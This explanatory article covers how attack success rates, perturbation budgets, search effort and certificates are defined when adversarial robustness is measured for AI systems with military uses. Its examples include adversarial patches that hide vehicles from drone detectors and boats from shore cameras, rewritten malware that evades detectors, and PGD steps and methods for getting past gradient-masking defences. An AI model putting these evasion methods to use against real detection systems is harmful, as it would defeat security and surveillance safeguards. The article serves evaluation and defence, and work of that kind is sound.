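# Perturbation budgets, query limits and access assumptions behind attack success rates for military AI

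## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of targets on which an attack makes an AI system fail in the way the attacker intended. The targets are usually inputs, such as images, that the system handled correctly before the attack. Researchers publish these rates for image classifiers, malware detectors and chatbots, and for systems with military uses, such as radar target recognition and cameras that watch a harbour for hostile boats. The rate depends on the system, but also on what the testers allowed the attacker to do and what they counted as a failure.

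### Adversarial examples

An attacker can interfere with a machine-learning model while it learns from training data or later, when it gives answers on new inputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "poisoning" for tampering with the training data or the model, and "evasion" for attacking a finished model through its inputs. Evasion requires no access to the supplier's development process, only control over something the sensor will record.

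Evasion attacks use adversarial examples, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as inputs that an adversary designs specifically to make a machine-learning system produce an erroneous output. NIST traces early cases to 1988 and to the spam filters of 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an efficient way to construct adversarial examples by computing how the model's error responds to a small change in each input value, then shifting the values in the direction that helps the attack. One of the groups, Szegedy and colleagues, coined the term and showed that image-recognition networks misidentified pictures that a person would still recognise easily.

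An attacker might want a model that detects vehicles in drone video to miss their truck. *ARMOR* (2026) studies nearly the same situation, car detection from an overhead camera. The attacker places a computed pattern, called an adversarial patch, on the roof of their own car so that the detector fails to find it.

The exact definition of an adversarial example is less settled than the general idea. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives three formal definitions. In the notation used here, x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, f is the model's answer and c is the true answer.

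- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The model's answer differs from its earlier answer.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The model's answer is wrong for the altered input.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The model's answer differs from the true answer for the original input.

The three definitions give nearly the same result when the model is accurate and the alteration is small. They differ when the model is often wrong. If the drone model mistakes a truck for a shed, and a patch on the roof changes its answer to "truck", the attack succeeds under the first definition even though it corrected an error. The definitions also differ when the alteration is large enough to change the correct answer. If the attacker drives the truck away, "no vehicle" is right for the new image but wrong for the old one, so the third definition would count a success even though the model answered correctly.

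### The threat model

A threat model describes the attacker that a test assumes. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities (the actions that the test permits). For the drone model, the attacker's goal might be to make the model miss the truck. The attacker knows what type of model the drone carries but does not have its parameters, the numerical values that training produced. The only permitted action is to fix one printed sheet of one square metre to the truck's roof before the drone arrives.

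Each part needs stating because each can vary independently. In *ARMOR*, the attacker always has the same goal and uses a roof patch, but the attacker's knowledge varies. In one condition the attacker knows nothing about the defence, and in the other the attacker has the defended model's parameters and designs the patch against them. Permitted actions also differ widely. Many tests let the attacker change every pixel, but only by up to a set amount, usually written epsilon, whereas a roof patch covers a small part of the image and can look like anything.

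Without a threat model, Carlini and colleagues argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A critic can always challenge the claim that the drone model "resists adversarial attack" by covering the truck with a tarpaulin, and the supplier can always reply that this was not the sort of attack intended. Once the supplier specifies the square-metre sheet as the attacker's limit, both sides know which experiment would contradict the claim. A successful attack with a fully repainted truck would still be worth knowing about, but it would not show the claim to be false.

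### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives a specific wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand, such as "civilian bus" for an armoured vehicle. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so for the best possible attacker the untargeted rate is at least as high as the targeted rate. Actual attack programs do not always follow this pattern. Carlini and colleagues note that trying each wrong answer in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted run, and they ask researchers to state which type of attack they used.

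The targeted goal, forcing a chosen answer, is harder than forcing any error, but how much harder depends on the attacker's means. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues allowed small changes across the whole image, they found that the targeted goal required only modestly more alteration, and that the gap shrank as images grew larger. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested printable hull patches, applied digitally to images, against a shore camera model that looks for uncrewed attack boats. The patches hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts, but none made the model relabel a hostile boat as benign in any of the 420 configurations. The two results are compatible because a hull patch changes far fewer pixels than an attack on the whole image.

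Missed detections and wrong labels also have different consequences for the defender. A boat that the camera misses still appears on radar, so a simple rule that raises an alarm for any radar track without a matching camera detection will catch it. The rule raises no alarm if the camera detects the boat but labels it as a fishing vessel. Reifschneider therefore reports separate rates for the two outcomes.

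A classifier gives one answer per image, whereas a detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a label and a confidence score. A detector can fail by missing a vehicle or by reporting one that is not there. Testers have to decide when a vehicle counts as missed. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), a study of detectors that look for drones' radio signals in spectrograms, discards every box with a confidence below 0.4. It then counts a signal as missed if no remaining box overlaps the true one by at least 0.5, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A lower confidence threshold would keep more boxes, so the same attack on the same recordings would produce fewer misses, but the detector would also make more false detections in ordinary use.

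An attack success rate also depends on whether successes are counted per image or per object. *DETOUR* (2026), which concerns attacks planted in a detector during training, counts a disappearance attack on one class of object as successful only if the detector finds no objects of that class in the image. If an attack hid four of the five trucks in a drone image, it would fail under this rule, but counting each truck separately would give a success rate of 80%.

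Attacks that cause false detections need a different denominator. If the attacker wants the model to report a truck in an empty field, there is no correctly detected truck to count, so the natural denominator is the number of targeted scenes without a truck. Adding a missed-vehicle rate to a false-vehicle rate is therefore meaningless. The harms to a military user also differ, because missing a hostile vehicle lets it through, while a false detection can draw attention or fire to the wrong place.

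### Two formulas and two models

Let N be the number of test images, C the number that the model gets right before the attack, and L the number of those that it gets wrong afterwards. Then

attack success rate = L / C

robust accuracy = (C − L) / N

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still gets right under attack. An image that the model got wrong to begin with stays in the count as wrong, since the attacker could simply leave it alone. The two formulas are linked through the clean accuracy, C / N, which is the model's accuracy without any attack:

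robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

*SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar target recognition, uses the first formula and also calls the result the fooling rate. This formula is common, but *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, divides the number of successful adversarial examples by the total number of adversarial examples, without requiring that the model was right before the attack. Carlini and colleagues also note that this requirement varies between papers.

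An invented comparison shows why the denominator deserves attention. Two vehicle detectors each face the same 1,000 drone images, with one vehicle in each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 900 | 700 |
| Lost to the attack | 450 | 280 |
| Right under attack | 450 | 420 |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy | 45% | 42% |
| Wrong under attack, as a share of all 1,000 | 55% | 58% |

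Model B has both the lower attack success rate and the lower robust accuracy. Its attack success rate looks better because the calculation excludes the 300 vehicles that it misses without an attack. If the testers attack all 1,000 images and count every wrong answer as a success, as the survey's definition permits, the ranking reverses (last row of the table). A reader who knows only that the attack success rates were 50% and 40% would pick Model B, which finds fewer vehicles with or without an attack.

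Robust accuracy describes the case where every vehicle carries the attack, which will seldom happen. If only one vehicle in ten carries it, model A gets 85.5% of images right and model B 67.2%, and the difference comes almost entirely from clean accuracy. A success rate is therefore of little use without the clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues list reporting clean accuracy among the basic requirements of an evaluation.

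The totals do not show which model better resists the attack on images that both get right. That requires testing both models on those images. Suppose they have 600 correct images in common, the fewest that the totals allow. The success rate against model A on these images could be as low as 25%, if the attack succeeded mostly on images that model B got wrong, or as high as 75%. For model B, the rate could be between 30% and 47%.

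### Attacking the same samples

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested attacks on nine versions of a detector for malicious Windows programs, one undefended and eight with different defences. Each version scores a program and flags it when the score passes a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds so that every version would wrongly flag the same share of harmless programs (0.5%, 1% or 2%). Even so, the versions caught different sets of malware. If the researchers had attacked each version using only the malware it caught, they would have measured each success rate on a different set of programs.

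For each test month and threshold setting, they therefore listed the malware that all nine versions detected. They attacked only those programs, and the success rate was the share that escaped detection. Beside each success rate, they reported the version's detection rate on all of that month's unattacked malware.

Attack success rates need to be read alongside detection rates on unattacked malware. One of the attacks rewrites parts of a program without changing what the program does. Malware rewritten this way escaped the undefended detector in 12.9% of cases on average, and escaped the version trained on the largest amount of rewritten malware in only 3.2%. But the undefended detector caught 70.3% of unattacked malware, while that heavily trained version caught 31.3%. A buyer who went by success rate alone would have chosen a detector that misses more than two thirds of ordinary malware.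 A third version, trained on a smaller selection of rewritten programs, let 5.1% escape and still detected 70.0% of unattacked malware. Li and colleagues recommend this version against the attack.

The common list has its own drawbacks. The weakest detector largely determines what is on it, so it contains the most easily recognised malware. Li and colleagues call it conservative for that reason, and success rates on harder samples could well be higher. The list also depends on which detectors are compared, so adding a tenth, poorer version would shorten it and could shift the figures for the other nine. It can also become short. The dataset holds 1,337 malicious programs for September 2024, but at the strictest setting the common list for that month had 54. Seven escapes out of 54 give a success rate of 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6% to 24%.

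### A rate is an estimate

The 1,000 test images represent footage that the drone model will process later, and the measured rate estimates how often the attack would succeed on such footage. For model A, where the attack succeeded on 450 of 900 images, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. Testing more images would narrow it.

The threat model and the definition of success determine what an attack success rate measures. Two rates are comparable only if both match, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Testing on more images does not correct for a difference in these rules, which include details that summaries rarely mention. *SAIPAS*, for instance, computes a rate for each class of target and then averages the classes. If an attack defeats 9 of 90 tanks and 9 of 10 trucks, this method gives 50%, while pooling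 all 100 vehicles gives 18%.

Ideally, robust accuracy would count an image as safe only if no permitted change could make the model fail on it. Testers can usually check only the changes their attack finds, and a better attack may find more. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the ideal figure for the images tested, and the measured attack success rate is a lower limit on the true rate. Even when the goal, images and scoring stay the same, both figures depend on how large a change the attacker may make, how much effort goes into the search, and what the attacker knows about the model.

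## The size and shape of the permitted change

A perturbation is the difference between an altered input and the original. A digital colour image holds three values for every pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these values by 255, so they run from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). If an attacker raises a value from 100 to 108, the perturbation at that point is 8/255, or about 0.031. An image can have more than a hundred thousand values, and the attacker may alter each by a different amount. To set a perturbation budget (epsilon, or ε), testers need a rule that combines those amounts into a single measure of size.

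### Four measures of size

Perturbation budgets usually limit an Lp norm of the change to the image. Let δ be the perturbation, n the number of values in the image, and δᵢ the change to the i-th value.

- L0: the number of pixels that the attacker altered
- L1: |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
- L2: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L∞ (L-infinity): the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

A four-pixel greyscale image has one value per pixel. If an attacker raises one value by 0.1, lowers another by 0.3 and leaves the other two alone, the perturbation has an L0 size of 2, an L1 size of 0.4, an L2 size of √0.10 ≈ 0.32 and an L∞ size of 0.3.

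The norm determines what kind of change the attacker can make. An L∞ budget lets the attacker alter every value in the image, but none by much, which can look like a faint haze over the whole picture. An L0 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels to any colour. An L2 budget lets the attacker spread the change out or concentrate it, but concentrating it uses up the budget faster, because doubling the change to one value quadruples its contribution to the sum of squares.

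A budget can also use other units. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, let the attacker rotate an image by up to 7.5 degrees or shift it by up to 3.2 pixels. A small shift can have a large Lp size even when a viewer hardly notices it.

### The attacker's problem

Once testers have fixed a norm and a budget, the attacker faces an optimisation problem. In the notation used earlier, where x is the original input, x′ the altered one and c(x) the true answer, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, state it as

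maximise J(x′, c(x)) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true answer. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true answer. If the true answer is "truck" and an attack lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.1, this loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30, but the attack succeeds only if another answer becomes more probable than "truck". Dong and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, in which the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model fail. Neither problem usually has an exact solution, so attack programs search for approximate ones.

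Changes too faint to see can add up to a large shift in a model's score for an answer. When the changes are small, the score moves by roughly w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ, where δᵢ is the change to the i-th input value and the weight wᵢ is how strongly the score depends on that value. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker shifts the score most by moving every value by the full ε in the harmful direction, for a total shift of ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each has a weight of 0.001, changing one value by 8/255 shifts the score by 0.00003, while changing all of them by that amount shifts it by 4.7. Under an L2 budget, the largest possible shift is ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which the attacker reaches by changing each value in proportion to its weight.

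### Where the customary budgets came from

Much of this research uses a few public image collections. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ship and truck, and CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes. ImageNet contains larger photographs, which models commonly take as input at 224 by 224 pixels.

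Jordan and colleagues give 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 as typical L∞ budgets. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still call 8/255 the most common budget for CIFAR. The value goes back at least to 2018, when Madry and colleagues presented a network trained on attacked images, a method known as adversarial training. Dong and colleagues list 8/255 as the budget this network was meant to resist.

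These papers treat the values as conventions and give no security reason for them. They explain that budgets are small because researchers usually assume the altered image must look unchanged to a person, and use an L∞ limit as a rough proxy for that. This assumption gives no reason to choose 8/255 over 6/255 or 12/255, and it is unrelated to what an attacker could do to a vehicle or a camera.

The customary budget has also varied. Three of the ImageNet defences that Dong and colleagues tested had a budget of 16/255. RobustBench, the current leaderboard for such models, uses 4/255 for ImageNet, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones. The MNIST budget of 0.3 equals 76.5/255, almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. Digits tolerate this because nearly every pixel is close to black or white. A black pixel can rise no higher than 0.3 and a white one can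 fall no lower than 0.7, so rounding each pixel to the nearer extreme would restore the digit. Rounding would not restore a photograph, because its pixel values are not split between two extremes.

A shared budget of 8/255 lets researchers compare defences across papers. But the published figures were measured only under that limit, so a military buyer still has to ask whether the expected attacker works under a similar one.

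### A haze and a patch

The roof patch from the drone example shows how much the measured size of a change depends on the norm. Suppose the model reads colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. One attacker changes every value by 8/255, while another covers a square of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, and changes every value in it by the full range.

| Measure | 8/255 on every value | 50 by 50 patch, full range |
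|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 50,176 | 2,500 |
| L1 | 4,722 | 7,500 |
| L2 | 12.2 | 86.6 |
| L∞ | 0.031 | 1.0 |

The L2 size of the haze is √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2. The patch changes 7,500 values by 1 each, so its L2 size is √7,500, or about 86.6. The haze is about 20 times as large as the patch by L0, but the patch is about 7 times as large as the haze by L2 and 32 times as large by L∞.

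The patch figures are maxima, which the attacker reaches only if the patch is white where the roof was black, or black where it was white. On a mid-grey roof, no value can move by more than 0.5, so the patch would have an L∞ size of 0.5 and an L2 size of at most 43.3, still far outside the haze attacker's budget. A patch that changed every value by the full range and had the same L2 size as the haze would measure only 7 by 7 pixels.

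A test at an L∞ budget of 8/255 therefore excludes the patch, so a good result is not direct evidence about patches. It could be indirect evidence if training against one kind of change also protected a model against others. Dong and colleagues found that networks trained against L∞ changes also resisted L2 changes better than other defended networks did. But Jordan and colleagues, who studied changes that differed more in kind, found that networks trained against small additive changes remained vulnerable to spatial distortions, and vice versa. A patch differs from a haze in both its strength and how it is spread, so a supplier who claims that haze training protects against patches should test patches.

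### The same budget at different resolutions

The change an L2 budget permits also depends on the size of the image. If an attacker spreads an L2 budget of 3 evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value moves by 3/388, or about 2/255. At 1024 by 1024 pixels, the image has 3,145,728 values, and the same budget allows only about 0.4/255 on each. Ordinary image files cannot store a change smaller than 1/255, but the attacker could instead alter about 585,000 of the values, or 19%, by 1/255 each.

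The L2 budget has to grow in proportion to the width of the image to keep the average change per value constant. RobustBench uses an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which is equivalent to 3.5 at 224 by 224 pixels and 16 at 1024 by 1024. An L2 figure is incomplete without the image size and the scale of the values. A budget of 3 on the scale from 0 to 1 becomes 765 on the scale from 0 to 255.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how image resolution affects the size of the change an attack needs. They shrank the same images to several sizes, trained a separate network at each size, and searched for the smallest change that made the network fail on each image. They measured each change by its mean squared error, which is the squared L2 size divided by the number of values in the image. Larger images needed smaller errors at every success rate. For the most robust networks, the error at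 which the attack succeeded on 90% of images fell about sixfold on food photographs between 64 and 400 pixels, and more than twentyfold on AI-generated pictures that the networks had to match to the program that made them.

The same results seem to support the opposite conclusion when converted into L2 sizes. The table gives the 90% points for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on the food photographs. The average is the square root of the mean squared error.

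| Image width and height | Average change per value | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 4.5/255 | 1.97 |
| 128 pixels | 3.1/255 | 2.71 |
| 256 pixels | 2.4/255 | 4.12 |
| 400 pixels | 1.9/255 | 5.22 |

A supplier could cite the L2 column to claim that robustness more than doubled at the higher resolution, while a critic could cite the average change to claim that it fell by more than half. Both would be reading the experiment correctly. The average change per value is the better guide to how visible the change is, because a change with a larger L2 size can still be fainter if it is spread over many more values.

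### Success rate as a curve

An attack success rate at one budget is one point on a curve, and Dong and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve, with the budget on one axis and the success rate or robust accuracy on the other. Testers can compute it efficiently by finding the smallest perturbation of each image that makes the model fail. The success rate at any budget ε is then the share of images whose smallest perturbation is no larger than ε. For an ideal attacker, this share never falls as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does.

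The ranking of two models can reverse as the perturbation budget changes, because their curves of attack success against budget can cross. Suppose detector A fails on every image once the perturbation reaches 10/255, while detector B fails on half of the images at 4/255 and on the other half at 30/255. In a test at 8/255, the attack never succeeds against A and succeeds half the time against B, so A looks more robust. At 12/255, the attack always succeeds against A and still succeeds only half the time against B, so B looks more robust.

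Dong and colleagues found such a crossing between two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, PGD-AT (Madry's network) and TRADES. Without an attack, PGD-AT was more accurate, at 87.3% against 84.9%. Under an attack that adjusts the image in repeated small steps, with a budget of 8/255, TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3%. TRADES was still ahead at a budget of 0.05, but PGD-AT was ahead at 0.15 (about 38/255). The median smallest perturbation would not have revealed the crossing either, since it was 0.037 for TRADES and 0.030 for PGD-AT.

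More recent measurements also show how fast accuracy falls. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for a small network design, PreActResNet-18, at four L∞ budgets. With a standard form of adversarial training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

| L∞ budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | 46.95% |
| 12/255 | 33.30% |
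| 16/255 | 22.29% |
| 32/255 | 11.48% |

These figures show how a training method performs at each budget and don't necessarily come from a single network. The last figure is almost worthless in practice, because a program that answered "cat" to every picture would score 10% on CIFAR-10 at any budget.

The same work includes a CIFAR-100 comparison that shows why results at a single budget can mislead. At 8/255, N-FGSM, a quick form of adversarial training, reached 22.68%, and a modified version called N-AAER reached 22.93%. A buyer would reasonably treat these as equal. At 32/255, both did poorly, but N-AAER still reached 3.46% while N-FGSM fell to 0.00%.

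As ε grows, the success rate approaches 100% for any model that does more than repeat one answer. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, since no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range. The model must then give every image the same answer, which is right for at most one class. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other. If a measured curve levels off well below 100% at very large budgets, this therefore suggests that the attack is weak rather than that the model is robust.

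Once the perturbation budget is large enough to change an image's correct label, a successful attack reveals little about the model, because the original label may no longer fit the altered image. The curve of attack success against budget is therefore useful only below that point.

### Results at the standard budgets

RobustBench ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a score when a stronger attack finds more errors. *VanillaBench* counts 186 defended models on four RobustBench leaderboards, 166 under L∞ budgets and 20 under an L2 budget, so none of these rankings measures resistance to patches.

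*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) presents the model that led the CIFAR-10 ranking in April 2026. The table compares it with three others at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack success rates follow from the clean and robust accuracies.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
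|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, Madry's model of 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, best model | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43% |

The CIFAR-100 figures also come from RobustBench. On ImageNet, where the budget is smaller (4/255), the best entries had reached just under 60% by mid-2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a model by Xu and colleagues first there. But a leaderboard can omit strong published results. Wang (2024) reported in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* beating earlier ImageNet records by 11.4 percentage points under L∞ and 14.2 under L2.

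Rankings can also depend on the attack. The leading CIFAR-10 model, modified with a method called MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put the modified version first on RobustBench. A stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranked it second.

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for why a change as faint as 8/255 succeeded every time against the ordinary model. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as a given class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure. A region that extends in almost every direction lies close to nearly any image, so a small change is enough to enter it. For the most robust networks, the number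 of directions was about 250. The researchers found this association between fewer directions and greater robustness across 18 networks, but they demonstrated the causal link only in a simplified geometric model.

Even against the best-performing CIFAR-10 model, the attack succeeds on about one in five images that the model would otherwise classify correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that more computing power alone will not close the gap. They extrapolate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors, and that robust accuracy would level off near 90%.

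### What people see at 8/255

The predicted ceiling led Bartoldson and colleagues to check whether the attacked images still matched their labels. Under attack, their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, classified the attacked version of each of these 2,629 images and marked their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the originals.

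Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. The team counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid, and some of these no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same wrong choice as the model, which suggests that the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class.

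At 8/255, part of the measured failure rate comes from images whose labels no longer fit. When the team removed these invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. The corrected figure is somewhat too high, because the team looked for invalid images only among the model's failures. Also removing those it had labelled "correctly" would lower the figure.

The team also estimated human accuracy on all 10,000 attacked images at 90.46%, close to the ceiling it had predicted for models. It assumed, without testing, that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the model classified correctly. The raters were also few and belonged to the team. The finding that some images change class is more certain than the exact percentage.

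Whether a change of 8/255 alters what a picture shows depends partly on the network under attack. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues review found that attacks computed on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Faint noise is often enough to fool an ordinary network, while a robust network may be fooled only when the attacker starts to draw features of another object. As defences improve, a fixed budget can therefore produce more invalid images. How often this happens in larger pictures, such as drone footage, remains an open question.

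### Certified radius

A certificate is a proof, or a statement with known statistical confidence, that no change within a certain distance, called the certified radius, alters the model's answer for a given input. Unlike an attack test, it also covers changes that nobody has tried. Dong and colleagues note that certified defences had become workable on ImageNet by 2019, citing methods including randomised smoothing, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

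Randomised smoothing wraps an ordinary model in a voting procedure. The system makes many copies of the input and adds independent random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The ordinary model classifies every copy, and the system returns the most common answer. If an attacker shifts the original image slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote cannot change abruptly. The proof finds the distance at which, in the worst case, the leading answer could lose its lead:

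R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius in L2, p_A is a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer, and p_B is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If testers know only p_A, they can set p_B to 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the system answers "truck" on at least 99% of noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the certified radius is 1.16. If the share is 90%, the radius falls to 0.64, and at 50% it is zero. The radius also depends on the number of copies tested, because the testers have to estimate the share from a sample. If the system answers "truck" on all of 1,000 copies, they can conclude with 99.9% confidence that the true share is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 1.23. If it does so on all of 100,000 copies,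 the radius is 1.91.

A radius of 1.16 is small for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Spread evenly, it allows a change of about 0.8/255 per value. The haze of 8/255 has an L2 size of 12.2, more than ten times the radius. Certifying that distance would require a σ of about 3.2, even if all 100,000 copies were classified the same way. The typical noise would then be three times the full range from black to white, leaving little of the picture to classify.

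Concentrated changes leave the certified region even sooner. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, which gives an L2 size of √3, or 1.73, and exceeds the radius of 1.16. The full-range patch of 50 by 50 pixels has an L2 size of 86.6, about 74 times the radius.

Certificates can also use L∞. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 (about 0.031). Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. An attack test alone would have given only the upper one. The tradeoff is a clean accuracy of only 44.73%, about half that of the leading model. This certificate does not cover a patch either, because a patch can change a value by up to 1.0 and the proof covers changes only up to 0.031.

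A patch outside the certified region may still fail to fool the model, but the certificate provides no evidence either way. A guarantee against patches needs a proof for a different set of permitted changes, in which the attacker may set each pixel in an area of stated size, anywhere in the image, to any colour.

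## Search effort: algorithms, computing time and queries

An attack test counts only the failures its search found before it stopped. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, each value in an image can take as many as 17 levels, so even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, permitted versions, which is too many to try. If the search is short or poorly suited to the model, the attack success rate comes out low and the system looks robust. A buyer who reads "12% at 8/255" therefore needs to know how the testers searched and for how long.

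### Projected gradient descent

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient of the loss J, which lists how fast J rises as each input value increases. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient, even for the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, and takes about as much computation as classifying the image a few times.

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient once and shifts every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. But the gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it. A little further on, a change that was raising the loss may start to lower it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each one:

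xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇J(xₜ, c(x))))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, ∇J is the gradient, α is the step size, and "sign" turns each number in the gradient into +1 or −1. The projection, Π, brings the image back inside the budget. Under an L∞ limit, it resets any value that has moved by more than ε to the nearest permitted value and keeps all values between 0 and 1. Suppose a value starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 3. Three upward steps take it to 103, 106 and 109, and the projection returns 109 to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes the value to 105.

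The loss can have many separate peaks, and which one PGD climbs depends on where it starts. Testers therefore run it from several random points within the perturbation budget. They call the repeat runs restarts, and they count the attack on an image as successful if any run makes the model fail.

An attack's computing time depends on the number of steps and restarts. A test on 1,000 images with 100 steps and 10 restarts requires a million gradient computations, which take about 17 minutes on a processor that computes 1,000 a second. With 10,000 steps, the test takes 28 hours. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many the search needed to converge. A supplier who ran seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) without restarts could still report that the system "withstood PGD".

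### AutoAttack

PGD works badly if the tester chooses an unsuitable step size. In 2020, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the RobustBench rankings, so that testers would not have to make such choices. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that shorten their own steps when progress stalls. One raises the usual loss, and the other raises a loss based on the gaps between the model's scores for different answers. The second helps against very confident models, whose usual loss can be so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth recolours random squares in the image and keeps the changes that worsen the model's score, without using a gradient.

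An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so the combined success rate is at least as high as that of the best single attack. If one attack succeeds on 30% of images and another on 25%, together they succeed on between 30% and 55%, depending on how much their successes overlap. Adding an attack that nearly repeats an earlier one therefore barely raises the combined rate, and a supplier's list of ten attacks may amount to only two or three different searches.

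### Defences that hid the gradient

Attacks that follow a gradient depend on it pointing in a useful direction. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge of the model, but none came with a proof. The researchers found that seven owed their apparent strength to what they called obfuscated gradients. These defences spoiled the gradient, so the search failed even though adversarial examples still existed.

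A defence can make the gradient less useful to an attacker in several ways. If it rounds pixel values before classifying them, a tiny change to the input usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. If it resizes or shifts each image at random, the gradient changes from one run to the next. If it passes the image through a long chain of computations, the gradient can become too small or too large to use.

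Athalye and colleagues found a way around each problem. They handled rounding by running the defended model as it was but computing the gradient as though rounding left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it leads to an adversarial example. They handled random changes by averaging the gradient over many random draws, and long chains by rewriting the search using other variables, so that the gradient no longer had to pass through the whole chain.

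"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences at the perturbation budgets their designers had chosen. Of the seven that hid their gradients, four fell to 0% accuracy under attack, one to 5%, one to 9% and one to 55%. These figures exclude adversarial training, which some of the designers had proposed combining with their defence. The other two defences both relied on adversarial training. One of them, Madry's network, kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). RobustBench now lists that network at 44.04%, so years of better attacks have lowered its accuracy by only about three points.

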